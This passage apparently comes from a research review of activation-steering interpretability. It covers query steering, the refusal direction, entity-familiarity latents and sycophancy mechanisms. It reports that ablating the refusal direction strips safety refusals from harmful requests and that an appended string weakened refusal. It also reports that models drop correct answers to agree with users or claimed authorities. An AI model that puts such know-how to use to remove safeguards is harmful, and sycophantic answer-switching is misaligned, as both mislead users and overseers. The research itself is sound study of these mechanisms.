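With SKOP, the model kept over 95% of the steering effect and scored 65.0% on ARC and 66.6% on GSM8K. It found the hidden value at 16,000 tokens 88.2% of the time, and wrongly reported that information was missing in only one reply in 100. The focus tokens lost at least 0.10 of the attention in 10% of cases, down from 31%.

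This recovery would be weak evidence about the cause of the damage if SKOP only made the vector shorter. To check, Luo and colleagues split a truthfulness vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and added each part separately to the most affected heads. Without steering, two benchmark scores averaged 72.9. The average dropped to 66.9 with the kept part and to 54.5 with the removed part, even though the kept part produced most of the gain in truthfulness. When they stretched the removed part to the kept part's length, the average fell to 28.2. So at equal length, the damage depended heavily on direction, and the direction that drew attention away from the focus tokens did more damage.

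The team obtained similar benchmark results on Gemma 9B, but ran the needle test on only one model with one formatting task. Ordinary residual-stream steering, which they ran as a comparison, hurt Llama more than query steering did, reducing its scores to 25.0% on ARC and 14.0% on GSM8K. We can't tell from these scores how much of the harm came through attention, because a residual-stream vector changes many things at once. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

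### The refusal direction

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied the residual-stream case using the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had found such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, saying yoga could be dangerous. Without the vector, it gave a list that began with flexibility and strength, so this is suppression in the sense defined above.

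Ablating the direction had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 1.4 points of the original. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that chat models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that it may represent another concept, such as harm or danger.

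*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* later computed 11 such directions from prompts that included harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma 2 9B refused, both when it should have and when it should not. The refusals differed mainly in style.

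Ablation separated the directions better. After researchers removed the direction computed from harmful requests, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or asked for something the models could not do. So a result about one refusal direction may not extend to every kind of refusal, or to the refusal–compliance vector researchers used to study politically censored topics.

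### Steering with attention frozen

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, worked with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the refusal vector at every token in one middle or later layer to make each model refuse 100 harmless prompts, and subtracted it to make the model answer 100 harmful ones. They measured success by the share of prompts on which the reply changed as intended. Then they repeated the experiment, blocking one route through the network at a time.

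To freeze attention, they ran the model twice for every token it wrote. In the first run, they left out the steering vector and saved every head's attention weights. In the second, they ran the model on the same text with the vector added, but replaced its attention weights with the saved ones before taking the next token, so steering could not change how any head distributed its attention.

They froze the OV circuit the same way, by saving the unsteered values and leaving the attention weights free. Two narrower interventions removed only the vector's direct effect. One subtracted the vector from the input to the heads' values, and the other subtracted it from the input to the MLPs. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell under each intervention, averaged over the harmless and harmful prompts.

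| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (QK circuit) | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| Values (OV circuit) | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on values only | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs only | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

In all three models, freezing attention weakened steering by far the least. The losses overlap and don't add up to 100, because later components use the output of earlier ones, so blocking one route also weakens others.

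The test has one small gap, because after the first word of a reply, the unsteered run reads text that the steered model has already written. If that text starts with "I cannot", even unsteered attention weights may suit a refusal. The first word doesn't have this problem, and refusals are usually apparent early in the reply.

A separate analysis of the same models agrees with the frozen-attention result. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the steered reply, and found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Of the 100 most important connections in Gemma, 50 led into MLPs, 34 straight to the output, 16 into values and none into queries or keys. Queries and keys together accounted for 7.5% of the top connections in Llama and 5.8% in Qwen.

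The team also trained two more refusal vectors by other methods, for Gemma and Llama. These vectors pointed in rather different directions from the original and from each other (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), yet the circuits they used overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlapping circuits might also explain why the 11 directions computed from different kinds of refusal have such similar effects, but this is a guess, because all three vectors compared here concern harmful requests.

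### What the heads copy

An attention head can pass on a steering vector's effect without changing its attention weights. The vector s is added to every token, so the head picks it up whichever tokens it attends to. In the three-token example, "$15", "pizza" and "the" contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of what the head reads. Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum includes s exactly once, and it still would if the weights moved to 31%, 51% and 19%. This applies the result that Torop and colleagues derived for values to a vector in the residual stream.

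Cheng and colleagues call the head's contribution its steering value vector. For head h it is

svvₕ = (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

where γ holds the learned weights of the normalisation step, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. Nothing in this formula depends on the prompt. The prompt affects only a scaling factor, which comes from normalisation. Removing the steering value vectors cost 47 points of success, nearly three quarters of the 64 points lost by freezing the values completely. Most of what steering does through the values is therefore this constant push, and the rest comes from changes that have built up in earlier layers.

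The logit lens gives some idea of what the steering value vectors represent. In Gemma, the vector for head L16H1 produced words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when it came from a trained refusal vector that was itself unreadable through the lens. This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers picked the words by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists include many meaningless fragments. The vector for head L17H6 produced words about harm only after the researchers reversed its sign, so this head was apparently removing those concepts while other heads added them.

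If a refusal vector acts in the same way when a model recalls a stored fact, an attribute-extraction head could still attend to the right name and copy the right attribute. The last token would then receive both the fact and a strong push towards refusing, and the push would outweigh the fact. This is a prediction, because Cheng and colleagues did not trace individual facts through the network.

### Why the results are compatible

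The vectors that Luo and colleagues tested could act only through attention, because a query affects a head's calculation only through the attention scores. Their experiment therefore could not have shown that steering works by other means, but it did show which changes in attention cause the damage. The refusal vector, by contrast, is in the residual stream and feeds into queries, keys, values and MLPs, but most of its effect went through values and MLPs.

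The two teams also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering still produced or prevented refusals, while Luo and colleagues mostly tested whether it damaged other abilities. A refusal vector might cause refusals through the values and MLPs and, as a side effect, draw attention away from tokens that other tasks depend on. Cheng and colleagues' finding that steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 12.84 to 17.63 in Gemma 2 2B is consistent with this, but they didn't repeat that measurement with attention frozen. A more direct test would be to ask factual questions during residual-stream steering and see whether freezing attention restores the right answers.

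In an unsteered model, attention helps determine whether a request gets refused. Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. Placing a particular string of text after a harmful request shifted their attention to that string and weakened the refusal direction. The researchers tested only one such string on one model, but the result suggests why freezing attention makes so little difference to steering. The heads need to attend to the request to detect that it is harmful, whereas a steering vector supplies the result of that detection directly.

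Vectors that improve mathematical reasoning also seem to depend little on attention. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors with reinforcement learning and added them at the next-to-last layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector that skipped the remaining attention step kept over half of its benefit. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head did little, while adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the benefit, but no single head accounted for the remainder, so several may have contributed. These results are weaker evidence about refusal vectors, which researchers usually add in the middle of the network, because a vector added so late has only one layer left to act on.

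Adding a fixed steering vector works better for controlling refusal than for supplying facts. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tried to store what a user had said as a steering vector and add it in a later conversation, using two Qwen3.5 models. When the prompt contained a fact such as the name of the user's dog, the models used it properly in 96% to 98% of replies that called for it, compared with at most 15% when the vector supplied the fact instead. Stronger vectors mostly made the models repeat the name over and over.

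Jumle's explanation is that attention normally works out, for each question, what is needed from the context, while a stored vector adds the same average every time. Refusing is much the same whatever the question, so an average can produce it. A constant vector can therefore override the retrieval of a fact but cannot retrieve the fact itself.

The frozen-attention result covers one behaviour, in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with one steering layer per model. Cheng and colleagues did not look closely inside the MLPs, although half or more of the most important connections for their original vector led to them. Some residual-stream directions do change attention. Ferrando and colleagues found latents for unfamiliar names that reduce how much extraction heads attend to a name.

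Successful steering is also uncertain evidence about how an unsteered model works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and made Llama translate English into Spanish. The vectors did very little when they were only as long as the change in activations that a correct prompt normally produced, and the effective ones were 77 and 26 times that length, respectively.

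This concern applies more to the attention measurements by Luo and colleagues than to the refusal vector. Luo and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 4 or 5 and added them in every head of every layer, and gentler steering may move attention much less. The refusal vector's length is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and Cheng and colleagues selected the vector for its effect at strengths of 1 and −1.

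## A direction for unfamiliar names that makes a model decline questions it can answer

Developers train many chat models to decline questions about people, films and places the models know nothing about, because otherwise they tend to invent answers. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 2 that marks a name as unfamiliar. When they added it to the activations, the model declined a question about a famous basketball player. In a separate test, adding the direction made the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to the name.

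This is the most direct evidence that a steering vector can block recall by moving attention. Che and Li (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026) later reproduced the steering effect but found that the direction does very little at the values it takes without steering.

### Finding a latent for unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough because a model can get a song's genre right by guessing, or have stored facts about a player that the database doesn't list.

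They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

The researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent that responded only to obscure songs would therefore rank low. They found a latent for known names by reversing the subtraction. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the unknown-entity latent is at layer 15 and the known-entity latent is at layer 13.

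The unknown-entity latent is active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. On songs released after the model's training data ended, it was active 53% of the time, compared with 6% for the known-entity latent. The latents' activity had almost no correlation (never above 0.07) with the probability the model gave each token, which suggests they weren't responding to unlikely sequences of words.

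On 800 held-out entities, Che and Li found that the latents only partly separated known names from unknown ones. An unknown name scored higher than a known one on the unknown-entity latent about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the known-entity latent, the known name scored higher about 87% of the time.

### Steering the model into declining

The team steered the chat version of the model by adding the latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. They used a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream. The model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities without steering, and nearly all of them with the unknown-entity direction added.

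Steering this strongly disrupts the model's output. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model, was born, Gemma answered Berlin without steering. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400 and called Barnhorst a professional soccer player at 500. At 700 and above, its replies questioned the spelling of the name or changed it.

Evidence that the model withholds facts has to come from names it knows. The 100 questions can't provide it, because the model had got every tested attribute of those entities wrong. For Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues give examples, including the refusal about the basketball player. In the reverse case, the unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, and the known-entity direction made it invent an answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, they did count refusals on questions about known entities. Steering increased them, though its effects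 were weaker than in the small Gemma model.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, in Polish, who various athletes were. The familiarity direction was the mean activation for 42 well-known athletes minus the mean for 84 obscure or invented ones. Subtracting it at layer 30 raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, and at the strengths where the familiarity direction gave 100% refusal, they turned every reply into gibberish.

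The push that produced 100% refusal was only about 0.4 times the length of the stream, although Brzezinka applied it at every token, including those of the reply. It's less clear how many correct answers the push suppressed. Many of the new refusals may have replaced errors, because on a separate set of Polish names, only about a quarter of Gemma's answers were right even for the most popular tenth of the names.

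### Less attention to the name

The attribute-extraction heads in Gemma 2 2B include L18H5, which promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and L20H3, which promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Ferrando and colleagues noticed that both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and asked whether the latents caused the difference.

To find out, the researchers steered only the last token of the name and measured the attention it received from the end of the prompt. The unknown-entity direction lowered that attention even for known names, and the known-entity direction raised it. As controls, they steered with a random vector of the same length and with the directions of randomly chosen latents.

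They then repeated the comparison over 100 prompts and 10 random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random one in all 10 tests for both Gemma models and in 7 for Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than the random one in 9 tests for the small Gemma model and 10 for Llama, but in only 1 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more in 9 tests.

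The vector probably acts through the attention keys. Steering only the name token changes its key but not the other tokens' keys, so the change doesn't cancel in the softmax. Steering can change the query at the end of the prompt only if an attention head in an intermediate layer has already carried the vector there. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the vector acts through the keys, but did not test this hypothesis by steering keys and queries separately.

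The evidence linking reduced attention to the model's failure to state facts is also indirect. The team measured attention on unfinished sentences but refusals on questions. They did not test whether the refusals would persist with attention held fixed, a test Cheng and colleagues later ran for the refusal direction. In the Gemma models, they ran the comparison with random latents at a strength of 100, a quarter of the lowest strength they used for refusals. At that strength, Gemma still answered the question about Leo Barnhorst.

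### The latent at its normal values

Che and Li designed their audit to test whether the model relies on this direction when it isn't being steered, since strong enough steering may trigger computations that natural inputs never do.

Che and Li first reproduced the steering. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at a strength of 400 raised the share that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33.0% to 79.0%. The share rose for every type of entity, by between 42 percentage points for songs and 52 for films. Ferrando and colleagues had reported almost 100%, but they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. When Che and Li scored the replies in their own experiment that way, the steered rate was 92%. They preferred to use a language model as the judge, after checking it against two human annotators.

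On unedited questions, the latent's score before the autoencoder's activation threshold had a median of 4.8. 95% of scores were below 15.8, and the highest was 31.7. Steering raised the typical score to 117.8, almost four times that maximum.

The main test used 400 new questions and changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Without this change, the model declined 37.0% of the questions. With the latent set to 15.5, near the top of its normal range, it declined 38.5%. The 95% interval for this 1.5-point rise runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the rise may be due to chance. With the latent set to 117.8, the model declined 49.0%.

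This null result would mean little if edits at natural values never had an effect, so Che and Li tested this with a refusal direction, built from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation along this direction at one token to its average for the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts.

Forcing the value to 117.8 takes about the same push as the published steering, but it raised the rate of declining by only 12 points, compared with 46 when the researchers also steered the tokens after the name. The two figures come from different samples of the same pool of questions. Most of the refusals therefore seem to depend on steering the later tokens, close to where the reply begins. The attention experiment steered only the name, so lost attention to the name is unlikely to explain most of the steered refusals, though it may add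 to them.

Che and Li did not measure attention, so their audit neither confirms nor refutes that part of the original work. By their figures, a push of 100 raises the latent's score by about 28, which takes a typical name to around the highest value they saw on unedited questions. The original work therefore measured the fall in attention at the edge of the natural range, and it is not known whether attention also falls at ordinary values.

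### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li also paired each question about a known entity with one of the same type about an unknown entity, then swapped values between the two. Without a swap, Llama 3.1 8B declined 120 of 400 known-entity questions and 299 of 400 unknown-entity questions. Each test measures how much of this difference of 179 questions one feature can account for.

Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the matching known-entity question. If the feature is enough to make the model decline, the model should now decline the known-entity question too.

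installation = (rise in declined known-entity questions) ÷ (natural difference)

Removal instead sets the feature to its known-entity value when the question is about an unknown entity. If the model depends on the feature, it should decline less often.

removal = (fall in declined unknown-entity questions) ÷ (natural difference)

A rescue experiment tests whether an effect passes through the feature. The researchers make an edit at an earlier layer that makes the model less likely to decline, then restore the feature to its original value at a later layer while keeping the edit in place.

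rescue = (declined questions that return) ÷ (declined questions lost to the earlier edit)

They applied these tests to the two published latents and to a simpler feature in each model, the difference between mean activations for unknown and known entities. The table gives each fraction with its 95% interval. A value of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
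|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

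High scores are possible. In a very small model, a set of 147 features that track whether a subject is singular or plural scored 0.95 for installation, 0.95 for removal and 0.88 for rescue.

The intervals for the published latents all include zero. They are wide because there are only 148 pairs of questions, so the unknown-entity latent might account for as much as a third of the difference, but it can't account for most of it. The swap also changed this latent very little, since its score differed by only 4.6 on average between the paired questions. The published steering raised it by 113, about 25 times as much.

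Llama's direction is the most relevant here. When it was installed at the last token of the name, the model declined 280 of 400 questions about known entities, up from 120. Each installed value came from a real question about another entity, so the edit was not unusually large. Removing the edit brings the answers back, so wherever the lost answer was right, the edit had suppressed the fact in the sense defined earlier. Some of the 160 extra refusals may have replaced wrong answers, because the judge counted any substantive reply as an answer.

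Yet Llama hardly needs this direction to decline. When Che and Li gave unknown names the value of known ones, the number of declined questions fell only from 299 to 287. This is most likely because other tokens or later layers carry the same information, much as a stored fact can have a second route to the answer. The pattern was reversed in Gemma, where removing the direction eliminated 61% of the difference but installing it produced only 27%.

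These results undercut the idea that Gemma normally declines because this particular latent is active on the name. As further evidence for that idea, Ferrando and colleagues had found that refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no component could write along the latent's direction. The audit doesn't contradict this finding, because it changed one token at one layer, and a direction can matter in many places at once. For example, removing Che and Li's own refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

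### Common and rare names for the same thing

A model may have a fact stored but fail to state it because the question uses an unusual name. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 entities, using a common and a rare name for each. For example, they asked "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names, so the model evidently had some facts stored that it didn't state when asked with the rare name.

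The common name also raised the known-entity latent, but this increase does not appear to explain the better answers. Copying the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6), while copying the whole residual stream at the same token and layer recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points.

Something at that token therefore helps the model recall the fact, but it is not in this latent. The copied stream may hold a better representation of the game, or the genre itself, since early layers retrieve many facts about a name before the model needs them to answer a question. A signal that the name is familiar did not make the model recall the fact.

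### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a different mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method rewrites part of the network as a large set of rarely active features and follows how those features affect a given word. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model.

A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing has suppressed these default features, so it doesn't need to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

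Interventions supported most of this. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Claude refuse, although the unknown-entity direction did make Gemma refuse to answer a question about a famous player. The researchers also had to push features far above their normal activity to get interesting effects, so Che and Li's objection applies to their experiments too.

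Llama's results partly fit this account. Making a known name look unfamiliar should remove the signal that suppresses the default of declining, and Llama did start to decline. Making an unknown name look familiar should have suppressed that default, but Llama declined nearly as often as before. This may be because changing one direction at one token is not enough to count as recognition.

The Claude study also fits the earlier prediction that a refusal can outweigh a fact without stopping recall. On the Batkin question, sport-related features still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. The method cannot show whether a stored fact would be outweighed in the same way, because it does not trace why attention heads attend where they do.

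A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline.

### Detecting an invented name without declining

If unfamiliarity and refusal are separate signals, a model could represent a name as invented and still answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this in Gemma 2 2B. They asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

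They then compared a direction for detecting invented names with a direction for refusing. They built both from the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For detection, they averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". For refusal, they averaged the rows for words such as "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the four chat models they tested and was almost identical in Gemma before and after chat training.

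This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the word lists overlap. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts for detection but against refusal. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, the two shared signs and the one opposed sign would leave a net overlap of one word. With five words on each side for detection and four for refusal, that gives

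cosine = (1/5 × 1/4) ÷ √(10/25 × 8/16) ≈ 0.11

Real rows are not perpendicular, but much of the measured 0.12 could still come from the choice of words. When the detection direction was computed from activations instead, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, which supports the main claim that the two are far from aligned. Galeone and colleagues caution that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest cosine of the four, 0.20, and declined every question about an invented name in their test.

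The steering experiments are better evidence. The direction computed from activations separated real from invented names perfectly, but adding it made Gemma decline less often. The team also amplified an SAE latent at layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Even at 50 times its normal strength, it did not change how often the model declined. A latent can therefore detect unfamiliar names very well and still be useless for making the model decline. This is compatible with the near-total refusals that Ferrando and colleagues produced, because they used a different latent at an earlier layer.

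Vicentino found a similar result in Qwen3.6-27B, reported in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities reasonably well (0.81, where chance is 0.5), but steering with it did not make the model any better at declining the right questions. Ablating 200 latents at once clearly made the model invent more. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. So intervening on familiarity features can also make a model lose correct answers without refusing.

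Galeone and colleagues got better results by combining the two directions. They rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on new questions. Gemma declined 73% of the questions with obviously invented names, up from 40%, and 60% of those with plausible invented details, up from 13%. It wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real things. But the researchers didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions, and in a smaller trial it did nearly as well as the rotated one (85% against 90%), so the rotation may contribute little.

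In a side experiment relevant to the attention explanation, they switched off the output of every attention head from layer 17 to the last layer, including L18H5 and L20H3, on a small set of questions. Gemma still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly, compared with 100% normally, and it declined 75% of the questions about invented ones, up from 60%. For facts as easy as these, enough information must reach the end of the prompt by layer 16, or by some route that doesn't need the disabled heads. Drawing those heads' attention away from the name would then not be enough to keep the model from answering. It might matter more for obscure facts, but they didn't test those separately.

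## A user's wrong opinion and the layers where the correct answer loses

A user can keep a model from stating a fact it has stored by asserting a wrong answer, without directly editing the model's activations. A chat model that answers a question correctly on its own may switch to B, a wrong option, when the user adds "I believe the right answer is B". Because the two prompts differ only in that sentence, researchers can run the model on both and look for the layer where the runs diverge.

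### One sentence of opinion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to seven models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models saw each question once on its own and once after a sentence in which the user endorsed one of the three wrong options, picked at random. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

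These rates overstate how many facts the opinion suppressed, because they include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, screened their questions more strictly, keeping only science, medicine and engineering questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters or the texts of the options. On 32.8% of these questions, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions made Llama 3.1 8B change its answer.

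To find where the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and gave each option x a decision score:

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

If options A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1 at some layer, their scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. The leading option always scores 1, even when it is barely ahead, so the score shows the order of the options better than the size of the lead.

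In Llama's first ten layers, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores, with or without the opinion. They separated around layers 16 to 19, where the correct option scored higher without the opinion and the user's option scored higher with it. In Qwen, the shift came at about layer 22. With the opinion, the correct option never had a clear lead at any layer, so the opinion seems to have prevented the usual preference from forming.

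The team's causal test is weaker evidence about which layers cause the sycophancy than it appears. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, where they judged the two runs to differ most (elsewhere the paper puts that peak near layer 23). Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, followed only by the conversion into logits, so the copied activations already contain the answer.

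### Who holds the opinion

Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate learner or an expert in the subject. When the claim was in the first person ("I am a professor, and I believe..."), it changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points. They conclude that models do not represent authority internally.

Their own third-person results point the other way. When the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe..."), every model agreed less often at every level of expertise, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Expertise now affected agreement too, which rose by 6 to 11 points from beginner to expert in the four instruction-tuned models (from 23.9% to 35.3% in Llama, for example), but not consistently in the other three.

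Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) also used the third person in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, and they found a strong effect of authority. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B questions from a medical licensing exam. After the answer options, they added a hint that a certain person "thinks the answer is B". The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and all four endorsed the same wrong option.

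On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. Hints from less senior people had less effect, with the chief resident's changing 291 of Gemma's answers and the first-year student's changing 68. Joswin and colleagues suggest that a medical rank influences models more than a description of someone's skills, and that models may discount what users claim about themselves. The earlier third-person results support the second suggestion.

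### Whether the correct answer is "erased"

Joswin and colleagues conclude that the correct answer is "actively erased" at a late layer. They used the logit lens to find the layer from which the hinted letter stays at least 5 percentage points ahead of the correct one. This was layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They also trained linear and non-linear probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, and tested them on runs with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma had changed its answer, the probes' accuracy dropped after layer 28 from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The probes remained almost perfect on questions where Gemma had kept its answer.

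The activations evidently point to a different letter after the hint, but the probes may never have been detecting correctness. The model answers these questions correctly without the hint, so a probe that had learned to predict the model's choice would score just as well. With the hint, such a probe would fail exactly where the model changed its answer, which is what happened. A non-linear probe has the same weakness. A better test would train new probes on the hinted runs, ideally at the option tokens as well as at the end of the prompt.

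The paper's steering experiment has a similar ambiguity. For each question, the researchers took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint at the layer where the hint takes over, and added it to the run without a hint. This changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average of these vectors over all questions changed at most 7%, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues infer that there is no general direction for trusting authority. But each vector may mostly encode the hinted letter, and averaging over questions with different letters would cancel out the letter information. Averaging only over questions where the physician endorsed B would show which explanation is right.

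They used the average vector only to cause wrong answers, and did not subtract it to see whether the correct ones returned. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, subtracted an authority vector, and the models then followed misleading endorsements less often.

Written reasoning gives more direct evidence about what a model can still recall under the hint. The paper describes recovery through reasoning as partial, but it gives only example cases and no rate. One question was about the urine of a diabetic man who had gone three days without insulin. Both with and without the hint, Gemma correctly worked out that pH and bicarbonate would be low and ammonium high. With the hint, it then chose the physician's option, which lists high bicarbonate. In that run, the model recalled the relevant facts and failed only at matching them to an option.

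In another case, the reasoning itself changed. Without the hint, Qwen correctly linked a caramel-like smell in a newborn's nappies to maple syrup urine disease. With the hint, it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, which typically causes a musty smell.

In both cases the correct answer is suppressed rather than erased, because it returns once the hint is deleted. But some of the lost answers may never have been stored facts. Without a hint, the models got roughly 60% of the questions right. If a model guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it would know about 47% of the answers and guess another 13% correctly, so about a fifth of its correct answers would be luck.

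Some evidence also suggests that a model under pressure still registers the error. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the attention heads that respond most to false statements with those that respond most to a user's false belief. In twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed factual accuracy (69% before, 70% after), so these heads seem to help the model resist the user's false belief. However, Pandey averaged over many prompts, and Gemma normally resisted on most of them, so the signal could be weaker in the runs where the model gives in.

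### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of the order of events. They patched the last token's residual stream, one layer at a time, from a run without a user's opinion into a run with one, to see which layers restored the correct answer. As a control, they used a prompt with no opinion in which two options had swapped letters. The model also gives a different letter there, but because the correct option's letter has changed, so this comparison shows when the model normally retrieves its answer.

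In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had almost no effect on the control run before layer 17, but it began to affect the run with an opinion around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the answer does. At layer 16, even without an opinion, the logit lens gave the correct option a probability of only 0.23, about chance.

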